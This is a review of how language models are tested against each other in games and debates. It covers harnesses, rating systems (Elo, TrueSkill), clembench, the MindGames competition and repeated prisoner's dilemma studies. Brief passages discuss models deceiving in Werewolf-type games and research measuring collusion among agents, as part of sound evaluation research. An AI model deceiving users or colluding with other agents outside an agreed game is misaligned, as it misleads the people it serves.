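# Testing language models against each other in games and debates: findings and methodological problems

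## Why language models are tested against each other, and how a contest becomes a score

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which have usually been fixed lists of questions with known answers. Every model gets the same questions, and its score is the share it answers correctly. In a newer approach, researchers have two or more models play a game, such as chess, poker or a bargaining exercise, or argue over a question, and draw conclusions from who wins or how each side behaves. Some studies use the outcome to measure skill. Others use it to judge honesty, cooperativeness or the ability to reason about another player, which requires a much less direct inference.

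### Why question lists stopped being enough

As language models improve, the best of them get nearly every item on a fixed list of test questions right, and the list can no longer rank them. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a tournament platform from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, reports that frontier models are approaching that point on lists including MMLU (exam-style questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Once a list is public, its questions can also end up in the text used to train the next model, whose score then reflects memory as well as ability.

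A contest has no answer key to leak, and the opposition gets stronger as models do. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena in August 2025, gave this growing difficulty as the goal. But some games have a ceiling. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the ten games of a later Game Arena leaderboard, notes that checkers is a solved game in which two perfect players always draw, and that the first player can force a win in Four in a Row. A group of perfect players would therefore be hard to rank at either game. A contest also doesn't rule out memorisation. Chess openings are all over the internet, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings partly explain why weaker models attempt few illegal moves early in a game and many later on.

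Another argument for contests is that some abilities only show when another party responds, which would be true even if question lists never lost their usefulness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of SOTOPIA, a 2023 environment in which models play characters with secrets and conflicting social goals. Models that did well on written tests of social reasoning did not necessarily do well when they had to interact with someone. This suggests that the written and live tests measured different things, but the best model in the experiment was GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

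### One episode, step by step

An episode is one complete game or debate, such as a chess game on Game Arena, from the first prompt to the recorded outcome.

Software called the harness presents the game to the model as text, with a one-line code for where the pieces stand, the moves so far, and an instruction to reply with a single move in standard notation. The experimenter decides what goes into that text. Game Arena leaves out the list of legal moves, so the model has to work out which moves are legal. Game Reasoning Arena, a different platform, gives the model the legal actions along with the state, according to its documentation, *Game Loop & Environment Design*. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request the board or the legal moves but never shows it the earlier moves of the game.

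Even the tone of the prompt can affect the results. *MEMO* (2026) describes five prompts for Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker, that give the same rules but present the game as a gladiator's arena, a spy mission, a spiritual journey, a friendly chat or a dry technical system. With the same opponents, changing the prompt reversed the results of individual pairings and changed the ranking. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the prompt similarly affects how often models bluff.

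Next the model replies in ordinary text. The same prompt can produce different replies because models normally choose their words partly at random. The experimenter sets how random the choice is and how long the model may reason first. Kolasani and colleagues got gains of up to 20% against an opponent that moves at random by turning reasoning effort from low to high. The experimenter also has to tell the model what it is playing for, which is easy to overlook. In Game Arena's poker prompt, the objective is to maximize expected winnings. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain, and its results would then be a poor measure of its strength.

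The harness then uses a parser to find a move in the reply. A reply can break the rules of the game or the required format, so the experimenter needs a policy for invalid moves. In Game Arena's chess, the model gets three more tries, with no hint of what was wrong, and loses the game after the fourth failure. In poker, the harness replaces a second illegal action in a row with a check if there is no bet to answer and a fold if there is. In Werewolf, a hidden-role party game, a player whose replies remain unreadable forfeits the turn. An action that the harness records because it could not parse the reply is called a parser default. Parser defaults deserve some suspicion because, unless the log marks them, a fold that the harness supplied looks the same as one that the model chose.

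This step can decide many games. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition to illegal moves. They then had the same model write a program that checks each proposed move and asks for another if it is illegal. Across 16 two-player text games, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro played without a checker, so the comparison measures how much the checker helps, not which model is better. Both models date from 2025. In Game Arena's 2026 chess tournament, the strongest entrants needed fewer than one retry per five games, but weaker entrants still needed five or more per game.

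After a model makes a legal move, the environment (the program that applies the rules) updates the position and passes the turn. The contest's designers have to decide how to handle turn order and luck, since either can favor one model. In Dark Hex, a board game in which the players cannot see each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games in data that Plomecka and colleagues cite, so a schedule that gave one model the first move more often would inflate that model's score. To balance turn order in chess, Game Arena gives each model the white pieces in half of a pair's 40 games. In poker, it uses every sequence of shuffled decks twice, swapping the players' cards the second time.

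Finally, the harness records an outcome, which the researchers have to define. Kolasani and colleagues call a game a draw when it reaches 100 moves. When a model timed out or its server failed, they dropped the game if the opponent was the random mover, because they wanted to study the model's behaviour. They kept it if the opponent was a chess engine, because they wanted those matches to resemble real use. Both decisions are defensible, but they mean that the two tables of results treat the same fault differently.

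A contest therefore tests a model together with its harness. Van Duijn and colleagues express this as the equation agent = model + harness. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) reports a direct test, in which the same models played under two harnesses with seats, starting positions and opponents fixed. In the board game Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max did better under the Qwen Code harness than under OpenCode in all six matched set-ups, while Qwen3.8-Flash gained much less from the same switch. After correction for the study's four comparisons, the p-value for the Qwen3.8-Max result is 0.125, so the experiment needs to be repeated before the result can be treated as a finding.

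Question lists also have this problem. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) argues that the top model on a multiple-choice leaderboard depends on a configuration choice that papers rarely report. Contests make the problem worse because differences compound. A small change in one reply changes the next prompt for every player, and van Duijn and colleagues give this as one reason why results with several models are hard to reproduce.

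### Opponents, payoffs and judges

In self-play, copies of one model play together, while in cross-play different models do. Self-play cannot rank models at chess, because one copy's win is another's loss. It can show whether the rules favour a particular seat, and how a model behaves with a partner that shares all its habits. But success among copies may not carry over to other partners. In the cooperative games that van Duijn and colleagues review, agents that had learned a game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models, which had no such training on the game, did no worse with unfamiliar partners, although in the card game Hanabi most of them scored very little even with copies of themselves.

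Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so doing well means beating the opponent. Bargaining is a general-sum game. Both sides gain from a deal and get nothing without one. Suppose model A takes 3 points from a deal and leaves its partner 2, while model B, in another episode, takes 5 and leaves its partner 6. B earned more points than A, even though only A outscored its partner. Recording such episodes only as wins and losses measures whether a model beats its partner, which may not be the trait the study set out to measure.

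The rules of chess determine who won, but a debate has no such rules. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, a 2024 survey by Guo, Chen and colleagues, classes debate among the settings with no external environment, where agents only exchange messages. If the question has a known answer, the experimenter can compare the final answer with it. Otherwise a person or another model has to decide who won, and judges have biases. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point to inconsistent standards and a preference for long answers. *JudgeArena* (2026) adds self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own output, as a risk when every model faces the same fixed baseline. Outcomes determined by rules avoid these biases, but every choice in the harness can still affect them.

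### From results to ratings

A tournament leaves behind a table of wins, draws and losses. To turn it into a ranking, many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each player i one positive number, the strength γᵢ, and sets

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player of strength 2 therefore beats a player of strength 1 two times in three. Elo ratings put the same strengths on the scale that chess players use. Plomecka and colleagues define the rating as Rᵢ = 400 · log₁₀ γᵢ, and substituting this into the first formula gives i's expected score:

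E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an exponent of −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 0.64. Because a draw counts as half a win, that score could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. In the basic version, these are the strengths at which each player's expected total score equals its actual total.

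Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference point for the scale. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model in their chess tournament to 0, so their ratings depend on the pool, the set of models that played one another. A chess rating of 800 from one pool is not comparable to an 800 from another. Kolasani and colleagues instead had models play a chess engine whose settings correspond to approximate chess.com ratings. They put OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, at about 758, slightly above the average human player.

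The formula also assumes transitivity. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should score about 0.76 against C. If C in fact tends to beat A, no three strengths will fit the results. The results are also noisy. A model that scores 0.64 over 40 games without draws has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.79, which includes an even match. Results against the rest of the pool narrow that interval, provided transitivity holds closely enough.

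### Construct validity

A precise rating can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) splits it into several questions: whether the tasks cover the trait, whether the scores agree with other tests of the same trait and diverge from tests of different ones, and whether they predict behaviour outside the test. Repeatability doesn't settle any of these, because a test can give the same score every time and still leave out most of the trait.

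In Werewolf, a player in the werewolf's role has to lie to the other players, and everyone expects it. If a model often wins in that role, its wins are decent evidence that it can deceive, but rather weak evidence that it would deceive a user who had not agreed to play a game. The model might also owe its wins to gullible opponents.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Only 16% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap*.

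Vocabulary is a further difficulty in tests with several models. Words such as "teamwork" and "discussion" have rich human connotations, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that the simulation may not warrant them. When a group of models outscores a single model, the gain may come from the exchange of arguments, but it may also come from better prompts or the extra computation that several models use. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), a position paper, argues that many systems called "multi-agent" lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments that the term stood for in older research.

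### How researchers have surveyed the field

The size of this literature depends on how it is defined. One search covered 500 Google Scholar results, plus papers from reference lists and a colleague's suggestion. To qualify, a paper needed an evaluation with a fixed structure through which several distinguishable agents, each a language model with supporting code, interact with one another or with a shared environment. Thirty-two papers qualified. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, meaning failures among agents that want the same thing, and roughly half measured conflict between agents with mixed goals. Only five measured collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation, all with party games. Few papers were linked to the dangers that AI companies' safety policies focus on: three dealt with persuasion, one with autonomy and one with automated AI research. These proportions are rough because one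 person did all the sorting and some papers count under several headings.

In their January 2026 survey, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues define the field much more broadly. They include any system they can describe by its players and each player's possible strategies, payoffs and information. That covers poker and auctions, but also teams of models that repair software, simulated societies of 10,000 agents, and self-play training. Most of the gaps they find are in theory. Designers rely on rules of thumb, with little formal analysis of how agents should decide when each knows only part of the situation. Many games have several stable outcomes, and the field lacks a robust way to steer agents to a good one. It also lacks communication protocols under which honesty is each agent's best strategy.

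## Clembench and MindGames: telling rule-following from skill

A model can fail at a game by playing badly or by sending its moves in a form that the harness can't accept, and a win rate counts both as losses. Clembench, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Potsdam have run since 2023, separates the two failures. MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, combined them in one rating. Its organisers later concluded that in one of the four games, the ranking mostly reflected which agents survived other players' mistakes.

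### Taboo under a Game Master

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, had language models play five cooperative games in self-play. In taboo, one copy of the model describes a word and another guesses it. Wordle, the five-letter puzzle, comes in a plain version, one with a clue, and one with both a clue and a second player who criticises each guess. In the third game, one copy tells another how to fill in a grid of characters. In the fourth, one copy describes one of three grids so that its partner can pick it out. The fifth is a travel-booking conversation, which the harness interrupts to ask the model what its partner already knows.

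The harness is a program called the Game Master. In one recorded episode of taboo, it gave the describer the target word "street" and three forbidden words, "road", "asphalt" and "drive". The describer had to begin its reply with the label "CLUE:" and avoid all four words. It wrote "A place where cars and people share the same space". The Game Master checked the clue and passed it to the guesser, which had been told to reply with a single word after the label "GUESS:". The guesser answered "Street", which ended the episode. After a wrong guess, the describer would have given another clue, up to three guesses in total.

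The quality score for taboo is 100/n, where n is the number of guesses the pair needed. A correct first guess earns 100, a second 50 and a third about 33, while three wrong guesses earn 0. If a player breaks the rules, the Game Master aborts the episode, and clembench counts it as not completed and gives it no quality score. Using a forbidden word aborts the episode, and so does leaving out the label "CLUE:", however good the description. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that their parser is strict enough to reject slight variations in format.

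### Completion, quality and the clemscore

For each game, clembench takes the percentage of episodes that a model completed and the mean quality of those episodes. It averages each figure over the games and multiplies the two averages:

clemscore = (average % completed / 100) × average quality

clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, the project's web page, accordingly presents the clemscore as an indicator of two abilities, following detailed instructions and holding a goal-directed conversation. Averaging the published figures for each game shows how the 2023 models came by their scores:

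| Model (2023) | Average % completed | Average quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.1 | 61.9 | 59.48 |
| Claude v1.3 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 37.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.9 | 43.1 | 37.02 |
| GPT-3 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 15.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 13.6 | 31.3 | 4.24 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0 | 75.0 | 0.71 |

Claude and GPT-3.5 have almost the same clemscore, but GPT-3.5 completed more episodes and Claude played the ones it completed better. That difference matters when choosing a model for a program that needs replies in an exact format. The gap between following the rules and playing well can also be very wide within one game. GPT-4 completed every episode of plain Wordle, but its average quality score was only 3.67 because it rarely used the letter feedback well enough to find the word.

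Falcon's quality score of 75 is misleadingly high next to GPT-4's 61.9. Falcon completed only two episodes in the benchmark, both of them Wordle with extra help, and solved both. Quality is undefined for a game that a model never completes, so clembench leaves that game out of the average. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) states this rule as part of the formula. The clemscore multiplies quality by the completion rate, which lowers Falcon's score enough, but the rule also affects models in the middle of the table. Claude completed none of its drawing episodes, so its quality score covers only the other games. If drawing had counted as zero, Claude's clemscore would have been about 32 and it would have ranked clearly below GPT-3.5.

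### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.4

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest clembench results, from nine models playing 14 games in 30 languages. In English, GPT-5.4 completed 98.1% of its episodes with an average quality of 93.6, for a clemscore of 91.8. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 94.1% with an average quality of 89.6, for a clemscore of 84.4. The set of games has changed since 2023, so these scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 59.48. Still, the best models now have little trouble following the format, and their English scores don't leave much room for improvement.

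*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) cites a user study in which people completed every episode of four of the original games (Wordle, taboo, drawing and the grid-picking game), with an average quality of 86.93. OpenAI's o3-mini, the leading model in mid-2025, averaged 82.23 on the same games. GPT-5.4's higher figure covers a different set of games, so it doesn't show whether the model beats people at these four.

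Further down the 2026 table, the order depends on completion rates. Nemotron-3-Ultra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly identical quality scores in English, between 74.2 and 74.3. Nemotron ranks third overall, with a clemscore of 68.2 against 65.6 for GLM and 64.8 for DeepSeek, only because it completed more episodes. It ranked 91st on LMArena, a site where people vote for the reply they prefer. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language once, with random word choice and no estimate of the variation between runs, and they warn against interpreting small differences. They also found almost no completed episodes in a few combinations of game and language, which they attribute to the parsing rules, so a low completion rate can result from the harness rather than the model.

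Training can improve completion much faster than quality. Li entered a 2026 contest for training small models on clembench games, starting from Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On the contest's public games, training raised completion from 27.2% to 78.6% and quality from 39.2 to 49.5, so the clemscore rose from 10.67 to 38.92. The higher completion rate alone would have raised the score to about 31. After the first and most productive stage of training, in which the model imitated successful episodes, its quality at Wordle was still zero. It had learned to submit valid guesses but kept repeating words that the feedback had ruled out.

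The gains also carried over poorly to unfamiliar types of game, where Li's trained model completed slightly fewer episodes than the untrained one (33.1% against 35.2%). Its clemscore on these games rose from 3.72 to 7.88 because it did better in the episodes it completed, but most of the improvement came from variants of Wordle, the game that Li's later training had targeted. A model might have learned the labels and turn order of particular games without becoming better at following rules in general.

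Small samples make these scores somewhat noisy. The contest's organisers scored the untrained Qwen model at 13.05 on a public validation set, while *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports a score of 11.91 from a team's rerun.

### When the partner is a copy

Self-play has practical advantages. A model's clemscore doesn't depend on which other models took part, so researchers can test a new model without rerunning the old ones, and Schlangen and colleagues point out that the cost is predictable too. But in a cooperative game, a model that plays only with itself has a partner that is unusually likely to understand it. If the describer in taboo gives an obscure clue that would baffle any other player, the guesser may still make the same association because it is the same model, and the pair then scores 100.

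A further loss is that the score belongs to the pair. Chalamalasetti and colleagues say as much about their metrics, and they also tried pairing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Their breakdown of the taboo results, converted here from percentages into episodes, shows what the mixed pairs add:

| Describer | Guesser | Completed, of 59 | Quality | Words guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 41 | 71.95 | 30 |
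| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 41 | 62.60 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 39 | 93.59 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56 | 76.19 | 48 |

With GPT-3.5 guessing, switching the describer from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the number of words guessed from 30 to 37. This supports the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 is the better describer, which the two self-play rows couldn't have shown. With GPT-3.5 describing, a better guesser made no difference. The number of completed episodes stayed at 41, which suggests that GPT-3.5's faulty clues were ending games before the guesser could affect the result.

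The table also shows that quality can be misleading when read alone. GPT-4 describing to GPT-3.5 has by far the highest quality, but GPT-4 playing with itself guessed 11 more words. The mixed pair's first guess was right in 36 of its 39 completed episodes. Its episodes with harder words, which would have needed a second or third guess, seem mostly to have been aborted, probably because GPT-3.5 broke the format. GPT-4 playing with itself kept to the format on those words, and completing them lowered its average quality.

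### MindGames and TrueSkill

A model that breaks the rules in clembench hurts only its own score, but in cross-play its mistake can give another model a win. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which this happened often. In it, 76 teams entered 944 agents (models with the teams' own prompts and software), which played 29,571 games. The games ran on TextArena, a platform for text games that shows each player only what that player may see, matches agents online and logs every move.

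The competition used four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields in each round, and whoever wins more fields takes the round.
- In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players chat and then choose, for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect.
- In Codenames, two teams of two compete. One member gives a one-word clue that should lead the other to the team's words on a shared board.
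- In Secret Mafia, two of six players are secretly mafia and try to eliminate the rest, who try to vote them out.

At the end of a game, each winner gets a reward of +1 and each loser gets −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the player or players with the highest total win, so an agent that earns a good total by cooperating can still receive −1.

An open ladder ran from July to October 2025. For the final stage, the organisers froze or newly collected the qualified teams' entries and reset all ratings. One division admitted only open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) of up to about nine billion parameters, and the other had no such limit.

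The ratings came from TrueSkill, a system that can handle teams and games with more than two players. It describes each agent's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ, the best estimate, and standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. Everyone starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. After a two-player game without a draw, the winner's estimate rises by

(σ²/c) · φ(t)/Φ(t)

where σ is the winner's uncertainty, t is the winner's μ minus the loser's, divided by c, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The quantity c combines both players' uncertainty with the normal variation in performance from game to game. With TrueSkill's usual settings, a newcomer who beats another newcomer rises from 25 to about 29.2. If the winner had already been 10 points ahead, with the same uncertainty, the gain would be only about 2.0, because the result was less surprising.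 Each game also makes σ smaller, so ratings move less as evidence accumulates.

A win has the same effect on this calculation whether the winner played brilliantly or the opponent lost by misplacing a bracket.

### How other players' errors raised ratings

Errors were common in the final stage, and each game dealt with them differently:

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with an error | After an invalid move |
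|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then a loss |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | Harness records "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | One retry for a vote, then elimination; the harness corrects doctor and detective moves |

The harness recorded unreadable replies in the prisoner's dilemma as choices to cooperate, so its count of zero errors there is not evidence of perfect play.

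In Secret Mafia, one player's formatting mistakes could quickly give other players a win. The two mafia face four villagers, counting the doctor and the detective, and win as soon as the villagers no longer outnumber them. On the first night the mafia usually kill one villager, which leaves three. If another villager then sends two invalid votes in a row, the harness removes that player too. That leaves two villagers against two mafia, so the mafia win without having to deceive anyone. TrueSkill raises their ratings as it would after any other win. The leading agents' games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game.

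Agents that rarely broke the rules were well placed to win through other players' errors. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division, from the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made them in 129. In 61 of those games, another player's error ended the game. The second-ranked agent, from the team Tungsten, had a similar record, with 63 of its 132 games ending this way. Errors were much more common in these games than the overall rate of 50.3% because the division had only seven ranked agents for six seats, so a single unreliable agent appeared in most games. One of the seven made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

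The errors' effect on the ratings is harder to estimate. Each leading agent played only one game without any errors, so nobody can recompute the ranking from error-free games alone. RLGaming's agent won about 95 of its 130 games, and at least 34 of those wins must have come in games that didn't end with another player's fatal error, so skill may explain some of its wins. The published counts also seem to mix errors by opponents, which help an agent, with errors by teammates, which hurt it. In Codenames, the small-model entry from the team In2AI won 39 of its 69 games, and 34 of the 69 ended with another player's illegal clue. If opponents had given all 34 illegal clues, the entry would have won only 5 of its 31 error-free games, which is hard to believe of the division's overall leader.

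Wang and colleagues conclude that Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma give fairly interpretable rankings, that the Codenames ranking reflects both strategy and avoiding errors, and that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects robustness in games full of errors. They suggest that a ranking from another contest shouldn't count as a measure of strategy if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median game that ends early stops before half its expected length. This rule is sensible, but they based its thresholds on the same four games they used it to classify.

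Ratings and total rewards also sometimes diverged. In the small-model division of Secret Mafia, team Odyssean's agent won 46.2% of its 106 games, so its total reward was slightly negative, but its TrueSkill rating was 18.4. In the unlimited division, the agent Revac_8 won 82.7% of its 52 games and had a rating of 13.9. Some of this mismatch is expected. The divisions were different pools, so their ratings aren't comparable, and an agent that meets opponents of its own strength should win about half the time. But Wang and colleagues suspect that wins from other players' failures also pushed up ratings in the small-model division.

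The measures also disagreed within the unlimited pool, where one agent won 77.4% of its games and ranked eighth while another won 66.0% and ranked third. Each had played only about 50 games, and their ratings are very uncertain. Total reward isn't adjusted for the strength of opponents, and a winning agent can increase it by playing more. It also favors agents that happened to play as mafia more often, since the mafia side won more than its share of games. Separate ratings for each role can address this last problem.

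### Trained models and added software

The most surprising result came in the unlimited division, across the three games other than Secret Mafia. In2AI won with a final score of 38.0, using reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. RLGaming came second with 37.1, using GPT-5, a far larger model, with prompts written for each game but no further training.

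In2AI's model led GPT-5 by 0.9 in the final score, which is an average of three ratings, but it was ahead only in the prisoner's dilemma, by 39.5 to 34.9. GPT-5 had the higher rating in Colonel Blotto (46.0 against 44.5) and in Codenames (30.4 against 29.9). The overall gap is within the uncertainty of the ratings, and In2AI had entered at least a dozen variants of its model, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score. It had also trained the model on these same games, with GPT-5 among the practice opponents. The result is good evidence that training can bring a small model level with a much larger one at particular games, but it is little evidence of which model reasons better in general.

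At least the prisoner's dilemma lead can't have come from GPT-5 forfeiting games, since no player could forfeit there. But In2AI did train its model to avoid errors. A validator checked each move and recorded what kind of rule an invalid move had broken, and the model received a penalty for it. In the small-model division, In2AI's entry caused no errors in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and gave illegal clues in only 4 of its 69 games of Codenames.

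Adding software around a model without training it further had mixed effects. STARS, which came second among the small models, used Qwen3-8B without further training and had it write and run short programs to check its moves. In Secret Mafia, the team Phoebus reported that GPT-5-mini won 15% of its games with minimal prompts and 70% when one copy assessed the situation and another chose the action. For RLGaming's small Secret Mafia agent, better prompts raised the win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%, but a module for remembering and making deductions about the other players lowered it to 16.7%. After the agent was trained on a stronger model's games, it won 45.0% with the same module. Tungsten also found that a memory module made its 8-billion-parameter model worse when the model had no further training. The teams ran these experiments themselves, against different opponents, so the percentages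 can be compared only within a team.

### A frozen pool of opponents

A live competition is hard to repeat because the opponents change or disappear. On the open ladder, some agents had inflated their ratings by playing weak baseline agents that were always online. To address both problems, Wang and colleagues released the MindGames Reference Set, a frozen pool of leading entries from the small-model division that made relatively few errors. It has three opponents each for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia.

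A new agent plays 198 games against the pool of reference agents on a fixed schedule, which balances seats and opponents and sets the random seeds for each game. The reference agents keep their ratings from the competition, so two research groups can test their agents months apart and place them on the same scale. Each agent's report must also show how many games were free of errors and how many errors the agent and the other players each made, so that readers can see whether forfeits explain a high rating.

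The pool suits some games better than others. Thirty games of Colonel Blotto leave a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a win rate, so only large differences can be detected. In Codenames, one of the three reference agents gave illegal clues in 17 of its 69 competition games, so a new agent will still win some games through an opponent's rule violations. Secret Mafia has only five distinct agents for six seats, so one reference agent must appear twice, and Wang and colleagues advise treating the resulting rating as a local estimate. The reference agents' own Secret Mafia ratings come from the error-ridden final stage, so freezing them carries some of the original distortion into every later score.

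Another problem is that the reference agents are all small models from 2025. A current frontier model may beat them so regularly that its results can't be distinguished from those of a slightly better model. Because the seven agents never change, developers can also train against them, as In2AI did with its practice opponents. A high rating might then show only that an agent has learned to beat these seven.

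## Repeated games and bargaining: measuring tendencies instead of wins

MindGames scored its prisoner's dilemma by who finished first, but economists who run such games with people mostly ignore who came out ahead. They treat the choices themselves as signs of a disposition, such as how often players cooperate, how much they give away and whether they forgive. Since 2023, researchers have done the same with language models. They want to measure a general tendency to cooperate that comes from training, but a model may also cooperate because cooperating raises its score, because the prompt hints that it should, or because it is repeating the result of an experiment it has read about.

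### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each choice earns a player the following points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

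Repetition changes this because players can respond to what happened before. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Defecting only in the last round earns 32, because tit-for-tat has no round left in which to retaliate. If both players know which round is last, both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

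The argument fails when the players don't know which round is last. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, and constant defection earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So it matters a lot whether the prompt announces ten rounds or a chance of continuing, and a low cooperation rate in a ten-round game isn't necessarily a mistake.

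### GPT-4's unforgiving play

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play 144 two-player games with two options per player. Each game lasted ten rounds. The prompt described the payoffs in words, listed the earlier rounds and gave the options neutral names such as F and J. The model had to answer with a single letter, which left it no room to reason. The first version (2023) covered only three OpenAI models, and the models in both versions are now several generations old.

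The study scored each model by its points as a share of the most it could have earned with a partner that played entirely for the model's benefit. GPT-4 came first, with 0.854 overall and 0.871 in games of the prisoner's dilemma type. The study's main prisoner's dilemma awards 10, 8, 5 and 0 points instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. There, two models that always cooperated would each score 0.8, while a model that always defected against a constant cooperator would score 1. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is cooperative, and Akata and colleagues attribute GPT-4's success to unforgiving and selfish play.

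The main evidence comes from games against a scripted partner that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating and then defected in every remaining round. It behaved much the same when the labels, orderings and cover stories were changed. Joint cooperation rose above 10% in only two variations, both with payoffs in coins.

GPT-4 scored well on these payoffs by playing in a way that is natural to call unforgiving. Nine defections against a cooperating partner earn 90 points, while forgiveness would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 the partner's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95. A player that cares only about points would do the same. But GPT-4 didn't consistently play to maximize points. It didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of a further round,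 and it started cooperating again once they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

The Battle of the Sexes gives clearer evidence of a weakness, because stubbornness loses points in this game. Two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. If they match, the player whose favourite it is gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't match, both get 0. People often end up taking turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, even against a script that took turns. It matched in half the rounds and scored 50 points, but would have scored 85 by following the script's pattern.

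GPT-4 correctly predicted the script's next move from round 5 onwards when asked to. When the prompt asked for this prediction before the choice, GPT-4 began taking turns itself, also from round 5. It could already predict the script's moves but had not used those predictions to choose its own, and a small change to the prompt mostly fixed this. Models that reason before they answer may do something similar unprompted, so the original failure is weak evidence about them.

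The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, some against the ordinary version and some against the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the predicting version. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not detectably differ. People also mistook the predicting version for a human more often.

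### Newer models and their partners

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, among them a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models did similarly well at coordinating and at reasoning several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three of them show how different the patterns were:

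| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

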